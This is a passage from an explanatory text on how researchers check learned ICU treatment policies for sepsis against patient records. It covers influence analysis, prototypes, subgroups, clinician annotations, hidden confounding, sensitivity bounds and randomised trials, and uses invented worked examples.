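A doctor who doubts a leaf's recommendation needs to know which past patients it was based on and how they fared. Doctors need the same information to judge the policy's estimated value, because a few patients' records may determine most of it. Researchers have developed several ways to find or summarise the relevant records so that clinicians can judge the evidence.

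### Removing one record at a time

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much an estimate depends on each record. They remove record j, recompute the estimate and take the difference:

Iⱼ = V(without j) − V(with all records)

Dividing the size of this difference by the full estimate gives a percentage, and they show a clinician any record above 5%. For weighted importance sampling (WIS), a record is a patient's whole stay, and a shortcut avoids recomputing the estimate:

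Iⱼ = wⱼ / (W − wⱼ) × (V_WIS − Gⱼ)

Here W is the sum of all weights. In the earlier example of five invented patients, V_WIS was 69.8 and W was 26.5. Patient 3 had a weight of 20 and a reward of 100. Removing that patient changes the estimate by 20/6.5 × (69.8 − 100), or about −93, so it falls to −23. Removing only patient 1 would raise the estimate from 69.8 to 100.

For fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a record is a single transition, meaning one state, the treatment given and the state that followed. The researchers' version of FQE scores a treatment by averaging over similar recorded transitions. A transition has the most influence when its treatment matches the target policy, its result is unusual and few other transitions resemble it. If an influential transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the policy's next recommended treatment, the researchers conclude that the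 data cannot support an evaluation, without needing to ask a clinician.

They tested the method on 346 MIMIC-III stays with low blood pressure, using a policy that gave the most common treatment among the 50 most similar states. Six of the 6,863 transitions had an influence above the 5% threshold. In one, with an influence of 29%, mean arterial pressure dropped sharply but the patient received no treatment. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so an intensivist judged the reading to be an error or a harmless dip. In another, the patient deteriorated but treatment appeared only in the next step, which the intensivist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers replaced the low reading with 80 mmHg and moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, neither transition exceeded the threshold.

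The second correction is less convincing than the first, because doctors do sometimes treat late, and a real delay would look the same in the records. The researchers corrected only what the method flagged, so similar errors may remain elsewhere.

An estimate with no influential records can still be badly wrong. In the earlier example, where the policy withheld vasopressors from every critically ill patient, WIS used only the 900 mildly ill patients, all with equal weight. Removing any one of them changes the estimate by about 0.1% at most. The critically ill patients have zero weight and therefore no influence, so the method would flag nobody. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an evaluation can fail in many ways that their method does not detect.

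### Prototype patients

Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, look for the kinds of patient about whom the records have little to offer. They train a neural network to predict doctors' choices by comparing each patient with ten prototypes, which are real patients from the records. The network turns a patient's history into a list of numbers, z, and its similarity to prototype j is

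sⱼ = exp(−‖zⱼ − z‖²)

Identical lists score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. Each prediction uses only the two most similar prototypes. If they score 0.9 and 0.3, the patient belongs 75% to the first and 25% to the second. These shares also divide the policy's estimated value into contributions from ten kinds of patient.

The researchers applied this to a replica of the AI Clinician, using MIMIC-III test records. A policy of giving no drugs again appeared to do better than the doctors, but that estimate mostly left out the patients represented by one prototype, who had received aggressive treatment and was probably severely ill.

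For patients like two of the prototypes, the AI Clinician recommended moderate fluid with a low dose of vasopressor. Doctors never gave such patients this combination, so the policy's estimated value does not reflect that recommendation. For a healthier prototype, whom doctors usually left untreated, the AI Clinician recommended some fluid, so the few similar patients who had received fluid got large weights in the estimate. A prototype gives a doctor a specific patient to examine where the two policies differ, unlike the developers' overall counts of agreement.

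Using prototypes lowers accuracy somewhat. The network predicted 57% of doctors' choices correctly, compared with 62% for a similar network without prototypes. In a sepsis simulator that scored survival as 1 and death as −1, value estimates were wrong by 0.46 on average with ten prototypes and by 0.40 with an ordinary network. An error of 0.40 is equivalent to 20 percentage points of survival, so the error was already large without prototypes, and they increased it only a little.

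The network also determines which patients count as similar, and a doctor may disagree with that grouping. With a tree, the criteria for each leaf are explicit, so researchers could simply show a few typical patients from each one.

### Groups that may gain or lose

A policy that is better on average may still harm some patients. Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, search for such groups with a decision tree that splits patients by their condition at the start. In each leaf, the estimated effect of switching from the doctors' policy to the new one is the average of

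wᵢGᵢ − Gᵢ

where wᵢ is a patient's importance weight and Gᵢ the actual reward. A few large weights could easily create false groups, so the algorithm penalises uncertainty. It uses an upper limit on the variance of the effect:

G²max × (1/ESS − 1/n)

Gmax is the size of the largest reward, n is the number of patients in the group, and ESS is the effective sample size. With rewards of ±100, a group of 1,000 patients with an ESS of 50 has a limit of 190, so the standard error is at most about 14 points. With an ESS of 500, it is at most about 3. Clinicians can also set the smallest effect that matters to them, and the algorithm then favours groups that clearly exceed it.

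In a sepsis simulator with 13 decisions per patient, the algorithm found four groups on average, while a version without these safeguards found 26. The algorithm also correctly found that one policy harmed patients with diabetes even though it helped patients overall.

Keramati and colleagues used MIMIC-III patients with sepsis to test a policy that imitated the treatment of similar patients. The policy's estimated value was 2.43 points higher than the doctors', with an effective sample size of 147. Their algorithm divided the patients into five groups. Three appeared to benefit from the policy, and two appeared to gain nothing or suffer harm. They caution that noise affects both the choice of groups and the estimate for each group.

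They also tested a policy that used vasopressors more often than doctors did. Three groups of patients, all with SOFA scores above 1, seemed to do worse under it. An intensivist had expected this, reasoning that aggressive vasopressor use is riskier for sicker patients. But the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because sicker patients are the ones who need vasopressors to maintain their blood pressure. A SOFA score above 1 is also a low threshold for calling patients with sepsis "sicker".

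*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) also warns that with limited overlap, the data may barely support a favourable estimate for a subgroup. According to *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), choosing groups by their estimated benefit alone can lead to unstable decisions. One remedy it describes is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty when choosing a policy. If a penalty of one standard error were applied to groups, a group with an estimated benefit of 8 points and a standard error of 10 would score −2. A group with a benefit of 4 and a standard error of 1 would score 3 and rank higher.

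### Asking what would have happened

Doctors may have an opinion about treatments that a patient never received. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking them how a patient in the records would have done under a different treatment, and adding their answers to the estimate of how well a policy would perform.

Treating each annotation as an extra patient would distort the results. Suppose half of patients survive and half die whatever the treatment, so every policy has 50% survival. The records contain one survivor and one patient who died, both given fluid. A clinician correctly annotates that the survivor would also have lived without fluid. If researchers add this annotation as a third patient, the data contain two survivors and one death, and estimated survival rises to 67%.

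Tang and Wiens instead divide each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations, so that every patient still counts once. For a single decision with an annotation for every untaken treatment and equal weights, a patient contributes

π(a | s) G + Σ π(a′ | s) g(a′)

where a is the treatment given, G is the actual reward and g(a′) is the clinician's estimate for each alternative. Suppose a patient received fluid and survived (G = 1), and a clinician puts the chance of survival without fluid at 60%. If the new policy gives fluid 30% of the time, the patient contributes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

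Over a whole stay, the clinician would have to predict the result of one different treatment followed by everything the new policy would do next. Clinicians can more easily imagine that doctors' usual care follows, and researchers can then try to use a model to correct for the difference between usual care and the new policy. Tang and Wiens tested these options in a sepsis simulator, using computer-generated annotations instead of clinicians' annotations and datasets of 1,000 simulated patients each.

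| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 77 |
| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 |
| Divided weights, perfect annotations | 0.013 | 994 |
| Divided weights, usual care assumed afterwards | 0.070 | 994 |
| The same, corrected with a model | 0.028 | 994 |

The last three rows have the same ESS, although the largest error is more than five times the smallest. When an estimate includes annotations, a high ESS shows only that there are many of them, and they may be wrong. If clinicians share a mistaken belief about a treatment, their annotations would make a wrong estimate look precise.

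Full annotation would also be impractical. For 1,000 patients, with six decisions per patient and 25 possible actions at each decision, clinicians would have to give 144,000 answers. Researchers using a tree could limit the questions to leaves where doctors rarely gave the recommended treatment.

### Advice only where doctors differ

A shorter policy leaves clinicians less to check. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) look for a small set of situations in which clinicians make very different choices for patients with low blood pressure. They trace the effects of those choices and make recommendations only for those situations, so a clinician can question each recommendation.

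This restriction also keeps importance weights small. If doctors split 55 to 45 between two treatments, recommending either one multiplies a patient's weight by at most about 2.2 at that step. But as with the most-common-action policy, doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for their choices, and the advice cannot correct a treatment that nearly all of them wrongly prefer.

For ventilation, *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* combines filtering of candidate policies with clinical inspection. It notes that developers typically train and evaluate a policy with a single reward function, and describes bedside use as a long way off. Filtering spares clinicians from reviewing dozens of policies, but a filter that relies on poor value estimates could discard the safest ones. By inspecting a policy, clinicians can find faults that its scores don't reveal, such as the ventilator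 tree's unhelpful first split at an SpO2 of 95.

### A report for one leaf

Researchers could combine these checks in a short report for each leaf of a tree. The example below is for the second leaf of the invented three-leaf tree, which recommends 500 mL of fluid and no norepinephrine when MAP is 65 or above and lactate is above 2. All the numbers are invented.

| Line | Entry | Error it could reveal |
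|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 decisions in 640 patients; norepinephrine already running in 1,100 decisions | The leaf mixes patients with different needs |
| Actions taken | Recommended treatment given in 500 decisions (25%), but in only 20 of the 1,100 with norepinephrine running | Little evidence for some of the patients |
| Outcomes | 88% survival after the recommended treatment, 74% after others | An apparent benefit that comes from comparing different patients |
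| ESS | 14, from 210 patients who start in this leaf | An estimate based on very few patients |
| Influential cases | 4 patients above 5%; the largest influence is 21% | Recording errors and unusual patients |
| Missing data | Lactate measured in 45% of decisions, carried forward in 40%, estimated in 15% | Patients in the wrong leaf |

The outcomes line seems to favour the recommendation by 14 points. Separating the decisions by whether norepinephrine was already running changes that impression.

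| | Survived after recommended treatment | Survived after other treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No norepinephrine running | 424 of 480 (88%) | 371 of 420 (88%) |
| Norepinephrine running | 16 of 20 (80%) | 739 of 1,080 (68%) |
| All decisions | 440 of 500 (88%) | 1,110 of 1,500 (74%) |

Among patients who were not on norepinephrine, the recommended treatment made no difference. For those who were, following the tree means stopping the drug, and the outcome of doing so is known from only 20 decisions. Doctors probably stopped it in patients who were already recovering. A clinician could reasonably ask the developers to split this leaf or withdraw its advice for patients on norepinephrine.

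The ESS line is just as discouraging. For an ESS of 14 among 210 patients, Keramati and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of up to 26 points on the scale from −100 to +100, or 13 percentage points of survival.

Matsson describes a useful measure, the share of patients for whom a tree has to use a missing value. In an example about predicting cognitive impairment, an ordinary tree splits first on a brain scan that 77% of patients never had. A tree with a penalty for using missing values avoids them entirely and predicts almost as well (area under the curve of 0.73, against 0.74). In sepsis, such a penalty might favour splits on mean arterial pressure, which staff record often, over splits on lactate.

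### Hindsight and plausibility in expert review

Clinicians who review these reports can also be misled by hindsight, which often makes an outcome seem easier to foresee than it was. The charts in Gottesman and colleagues' study included measurements from after the flagged transition. These helped the intensivist recognise a probable recording error, but they also made it easier to dismiss the low pressure as harmless. If the patient had died an hour later, the same reading might have looked like a missed emergency.

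Plausibility can also mislead reviewers, because an experienced doctor can find a physiological reason for almost any result, as with the SOFA groups above. Tang and Wiens note that expert review of recommendations is hard to standardise and may suffer from confirmation bias.

Researchers could reduce both problems by showing clinicians the chart only up to the decision and recording their judgement before revealing the rest. They could also mix in unflagged charts and replace some of the policy's recommendations with random ones. If clinicians approved 85% of the real recommendations and 80% of the random ones, their approval would be little evidence for the policy.

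### Acceptance and better decisions

Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians used AI recommendations for treating sepsis that came with explanations, in real patient cases. The explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI. This helps only if the advice is good, which is impossible to tell from past cases because nobody knows how the patient would have done on the recommended dose.

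A simulation can include advice that researchers already know to be dangerous. The following invented results show why this matters.

| | Doctors follow safe advice | Doctors follow unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% |
| Explanation A | 85% | 45% |
| Explanation B | 75% | 10% |

Explanation A makes doctors follow all advice more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Explanation B prevents most of the dangerous decisions. If nine in ten recommendations were safe, overall acceptance would rise from 66% to 81% with A and only to 68.5% with B, so A would wrongly appear better in a study that measured only acceptance.

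*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used both safe and unsafe recommendations with explanations. Three of the five authors had also worked on the AI Clinician. Eye tracking can show whether a doctor looked at an explanation, but to learn whether the explanation helped, researchers also need to compare the doses chosen with and without it.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive-care physicians each spent about an hour in a physical simulation. The researchers recruited them partly by convenience and partly through advertising at one London hospital group, and 21% reported some experience of AI research. Such volunteers may be better than most doctors at questioning a computer's advice, or may trust it more readily.

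Sivaraman and colleagues' finding about confidence is therefore evidence of greater acceptance, not of better decisions. They also found that clinicians often "negotiated", following some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying others. For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluid but wait before starting the vasopressor. This may be sensible, but the resulting treatment differs from both the policy's recommendation and the doctor's usual care, so the policy's estimated value no longer applies.

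## Why records alone cannot validate a readable policy

A clinician who inspects a leaf can see which treatments its patients received and their outcomes. But the policy's value also depends on what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment, which nobody observed. Researchers can estimate those outcomes only by making assumptions, and no amount of patient data can confirm the most important one.

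### Three assumptions

In the following table, Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a, whether or not a doctor gave it. H is everything in the record up to the decision.

| Assumption | What it requires | Can researchers check it in the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Patients who received a had the outcome Y(a) that the policy would produce by choosing a | Partly |
| Overlap | Doctors sometimes chose a wherever the policy would choose it: μ(a \| H) > 0 | Yes, for recorded variables |
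| No unmeasured confounding | Among patients with the same H, the doctors' choice is unrelated to Y(a), at every decision | No |

The consistency assumption fails when one label covers different treatments. For example, the AI Clinician's top fluid level includes very different volumes, so survival among patients at that level does not show the effect of the one volume the policy recommends. Researchers can examine the spread of doses within a level, but the records may omit other differences, such as how quickly a nurse gave the fluid.

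If all three assumptions hold and there are enough patients, importance sampling gives the policy's true value. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) proves this and argues that the last assumption almost always fails when nobody knows exactly how the decisions were made. Clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and little of that reaches the record in coded form. To test the assumption, researchers would need to know how treated patients would have done without treatment and how untreated patients would have done with it.

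### One leaf, three worlds

Suppose 1,000 past patients reach the same leaf of a decision tree, where the decision is whether to give a drug. Doctors gave the drug to 500 of them, of whom 210 (42%) died. Of the other 500, 90 (18%) died. At least three explanations fit these invented figures.

The drug may be harmful. If the two groups were equally sick, it raised mortality from 18% to 42%.

The drug may also do nothing. Suppose half of the patients were mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors noticed the difference, but nobody recorded it. They gave the drug to 100 of the mildly ill patients and 400 of the severely ill ones. The treated patients then did worse because more of them were severely ill.

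With the same split, the drug could even lower mortality in both groups, from 7.5% to 5% in mild illness and from 60% to 51.25% in severe illness.

| | Mild, treated | Severe, treated | Mild, untreated | Severe, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Deaths if the drug does nothing | 10 | 200 | 40 | 50 |
| Deaths if the drug helps | 5 | 205 | 30 | 60 |

Each row of deaths adds up to 210 among the treated and 90 among the untreated, as in the records. But the explanations imply very different results for a new policy.

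| | Deaths in the records | Deaths if all 1,000 get the drug | Deaths if nobody gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug harms | 300 | 420 | 180 |
| Drug does nothing | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Drug helps | 300 | 281 | 338 |

A tree that chose treatments by recorded survival would recommend withholding the drug in all three worlds, with identical wording in the leaf. Depending on the world, following that advice would prevent 120 deaths compared with current care, make no difference, or cause 38 more deaths. The usual statistical checks would not reveal the problem, because half of the patients went without the drug and the effective sample size would be 500. Records from a million patients in the same proportions would still fit all three explanations equally well.

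*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), a study of a real rule with a single threshold, has a similar problem. It examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment for SOFA and other recorded differences, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.85). The protocol may have saved lives, but the published percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 patients treated according to it never reached the threshold, so their doctors followed it simply because the patients needed less norepinephrine. de Nadal cautions that the study cannot establish cause and effect.

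### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with a limit on its strength. Researchers then calculate the best and worst values a policy could have within that limit. Namkoong and colleagues assume that, for two patients with the same record, a hidden factor can multiply the odds of treatment by at most Γ (gamma). Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the example with hidden severity, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severely ill patients and 1 to 4 for mildly ill ones, so Γ is 16.

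With Γ = 2, the 500 untreated patients would have had between half and twice the treated patients' odds of death if they had received the drug. Treated mortality was 42%, or odds of 0.72, so the untreated patients' odds would have been between 0.36 and 1.45, which is 27% to 59% mortality. Averaging this with the 42% seen in the treated half gives 34% to 51% for the whole leaf. The same calculation for other values of Γ gives these ranges.

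| Limit Γ | Mortality if everyone gets the drug | Mortality if nobody gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 18% |
| 2 | 34–51% | 14–24% |
| 3.3 | 30–56% | 12–30% |
| 16 | 23–67% | 10–48% |
| No limit | 21–71% | 9–59% |

Below a Γ of 3.3, the drug looks harmful whatever the hidden factor is. At 3.3 the two ranges meet, and the drug may have no effect, but only if the hidden factor predicts death perfectly. Severity in the example predicts death less well, so it has to influence treatment much more strongly to produce the same figures.

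Researchers cannot estimate Γ from the records, so they have to choose it. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who make such decisions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, compare hidden factors with recorded ones. In lung cancer prevention, for example, they consider it very unlikely that an unrecorded factor matters more than smoking. No variable in an intensive care chart is as dominant as smoking is there, and a doctor's overall impression of a patient could plausibly matter as much as lactate.

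### Small biases over many decisions

Even a weak hidden factor can ruin an estimate if it influences every decision. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy example, restated here in medical terms. Half of all patients survive regardless of treatment, and doctors can partly sense which ones will. With Γ = 2, doctors treat 59% of future survivors and 41% of the other patients at each decision.

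A policy of always treating has a true survival rate of 50%. Off-policy evaluation estimates this rate at 59% after one decision, 89% after six, and 99.8% after eighteen, because the patients whom doctors treated every time were nearly all future survivors. The estimate for never treating falls to 0.2%. More records would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

To obtain useful limits, Namkoong and colleagues assume that a hidden factor affects only one decision. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also affects survival. They assume that after that decision, doctors follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

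The researchers tested their method in a sepsis simulator, where they knew the true effects. They compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and giving them was better. To create confounding, they made the simulated doctors more likely to give antibiotics to patients who were going to do well (69%) than to the others (31%), which corresponds to Γ = 5. With a crude method, which shrinks every good result and enlarges every bad one by the factor Γ, the two policies' ranges began to overlap at Γ = 1.75. With the researchers' own method, the better policy stayed ahead up to Γ = 5.6, which is more confounding than the simulation contained.

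This is encouraging for a single early decision about antibiotics. It applies less well to fluids and vasopressors, because doctors reassess the patient at the bedside every few hours and may each time act on something that isn't in the records. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten decisions, and a stay in the AI Clinician's data could include eighteen decisions.

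Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow for hidden factors at every decision. Their method changes fitted Q-evaluation and Q-learning so that each backward step uses a pessimistic average. Suppose doctors choose an action half the time, and a hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds of that choice relative to the average for the state. The worst third of recorded results then gets a weight of 1.5, and the rest get 0.75. If the next states are worth 90, 60 and 30 with equal probability, the action is valued at 52.5 instead of the ordinary average of 60. The method repeats this at every step, so the estimate becomes more conservative as the number of decisions grows.

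In exchange, the hidden factors must be memoryless, meaning they may depend on the patient's current recorded state but not directly on their own past. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under certain technical conditions, this follows if the recorded states satisfy the Markov property. Researchers can test that property by checking whether earlier states improve predictions of the next one. If they do, the property fails, but adding the earlier states to the current one may restore it.

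Bruns-Smith and Zhou illustrate the method with a case study of sepsis in MIMIC-III, where the memoryless assumption is hard to satisfy. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, lasts for the whole stay, and they say their method does not cover persistent factors, such as a patient's medical history. When the Markov test fails and persistent factors are the main concern, they advise collecting better measurements or using a partially observed model. Even when the test succeeds, the result is a range of values that depends on the chosen limit, so the sepsis case study cannot show that a policy would help patients.

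*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives limits on a policy's value when decisions continue indefinitely, and demonstrates them in a simple grid world. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate the tightest possible limits and extend the method to finding policies that do better than an existing standard of care. That comparison suits intensive care, where a new policy has to improve on what doctors already do.

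### Asking doctors what is missing

Supporters of readable policies can reply that experts who understand a rule can name the confounders it leaves out. Gottesman and colleagues write that no statistical test can confirm that the data contain every confounder, and they similarly recommend asking clinicians whether the patient description lacks anything important.

A doctor who reads the tree's rule "MAP below 65, lactate above 2: no drug" might object that the decision would depend on mottled skin, a sign of poor blood flow. If nurses had described the skin in their notes, researchers could split the 1,000 patients by whether they had mottling. If mottling identified the severely ill patients and the drug did nothing, mortality would be 50% in the mottled group and 10% in the other, with or without the drug. The apparent harm would vanish, and the doctor's objection would have shown that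 the rule rested on a false assumption that treated and untreated patients were equally ill.

The assumption may still be false even if the doctor has no objection. The doctors who treated those patients may have relied on impressions they could not have put into words. A reviewer who reads the leaf years later has not seen the patients and may not think of what mattered. Adding mottled skin does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because another unrecorded difference could distort the comparison within each new group. Expert review can make the assumption more plausible, and the objections can guide the choice of Γ, but a lack of further objections never proves that nothing is missing.

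### Better evidence from past patients

In target-trial emulation, researchers first describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who may enter, when follow-up starts and which strategies to compare. They then apply the same rules to past patients. This prevents timing errors. For example, a patient who dies two hours into shock without vasopressin could still have received it by hour six, so the death is as compatible with a strategy of starting within six hours as with one of starting later. A careless analysis would count the death only against late treatment.

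*Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* emulates a trial comparing vasopressin started within six hours with usual care. The main outcome is death in intensive care within 30 days. This design handles timing much better than a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients. But it is still valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and survival, so it could not distinguish the three worlds.

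Researchers can use a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the patients changes their treatment, to estimate whether a drug helps or harms the patients in a leaf. Suppose a drug shortage ends and the share of patients in the leaf who receive the drug rises by 40 percentage points, equally among the mildly and severely ill. Mortality would rise by 9.6 points if the drug is harmful, stay the same if it has no effect, and fall by about 2.3 points if it helps. Researchers must still assume that nothing else affecting survival changed at the same time, and they may need thousands of patients to detect the 2.3-point fall. They also have to find an event that affected the particular treatment they are studying.

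External data help most when they contain something the original records lack. Another hospital may have recorded the skin findings, or its doctors may have treated nearly everyone in the leaf. If its patients were otherwise similar, their mortality would be about 42%, 30% or 28%, depending on which explanation is right. A hospital whose doctors have the same habits is much less informative, because hidden severity would produce the same misleading difference there. This is a reason to be cautious about OVISS, the vasopressin study whose favourable association held up in several external databases.

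### Running the tree without showing its advice

Prospective testing can begin with silent running, in which software applies the tree to current patients without showing anyone its recommendations. Researchers learn how many patients reach each leaf, how often doctors depart from the tree's recommendation, and whether the inputs are available when the decision is due. For example, a lactate value that appears in the finished dataset may reach the bedside two hours too late.

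Researchers could also ask doctors to record their reasons whenever their treatment differs from the tree's hidden recommendation. Recording the reasons before the outcome is known avoids hindsight, and the reasons may reveal a missing confounder. But every patient still receives the doctors' treatment, so estimating the policy's value from a silent run has the same problem as estimating it from old records.

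Next, researchers could show doctors the tree's advice and, under close supervision, let them accept or reject it. They would learn how the tree changes treatment and whether it causes obvious problems. They would still need a randomised trial to find out whether patients do better.

### A randomised trial of one disputed leaf

A tree has an advantage here because researchers can test a single leaf. They would enrol patients who reach the leaf for the first time and randomly assign them to its recommendation or the alternative. Each patient would keep that assignment throughout the stay, since they may return to the leaf every four hours. Both treatments would have to be within current practice. For example, a leaf that withheld vasopressors at a MAP of 45 would be too dangerous to test.

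Random assignment gives each group about the same mix of mild and severe illness, even if nobody can measure severity. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected mortality rates. If the drug helps as in the example, mortality would be 33.75% without it and 28.125% with it. The formula gives about 1,055 patients per group, or 2,110 in total. If the drug harms, with mortality of 42% against 18%, 108 patients would be enough. If it does nothing, a trial of 2,110 would find a difference near zero, with a margin of about 4 percentage points either way.

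Doctors will not always follow the assignment. If 20% of each group received the other group's treatment, the expected difference would shrink from 5.6 to 3.4 points, and the trial would need nearly 5,900 patients. The trial would also test only one leaf, so its result would not validate the rest of the tree.

### VASSPR and the status of learned policies

A recent trial on a similar scale tested two thresholds for a single split. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, VASSPR, which compared starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until 0.4. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched between the two thresholds every month, starting with one chosen at random. The electronic order gave nurses the threshold to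 use, but doctors could override it.

The researchers planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. They expected about 600 patients never to reach even the lower threshold, so the drug would have had to reduce mortality by about 7.7 percentage points among the rest to produce that fall. A trial that enrolled patients only when they reached the disputed leaf would avoid this dilution.

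VASSPR enrolled 3,959 adults. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports that survival and recovery did not differ significantly between the strategies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the lower threshold.

This result makes it less likely that simply starting vasopressin earlier saves many lives, as some readers had taken OVISS to show. It does not directly test the OVISS rule, which chooses when to start the drug for each patient, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, outcomes in the OVISS data worsened when doctors started even earlier than the rule advised, so a threshold of 0.1 may have been too early for some patients. The rule could still help by choosing the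 right patients and times, but showing that would require a separate trial.

A smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic uses software in the record system to randomise patients to early or later vasopressin. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists patients on more than 5 µg/min of norepinephrine as eligible. The main outcome is the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin starts, according to the trial-registry copy on Syfrah, so the trial can show whether the software changes treatment but was not designed mainly to detect a difference in survival. The registry entry, last updated in March 2026, gives 1 May 2026 as the completion date. This trial also tests fixed timing strategies rather than a policy learned from records.

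Only three of the 50 studies in the review cited in the first section tested a learned policy prospectively. Neither the AI Clinician study nor OVISS randomised patients to treatment under its policy. Lesnick, who reviewed OVISS for the website JournalFeed, found it fascinating but would not change practice without better evidence.
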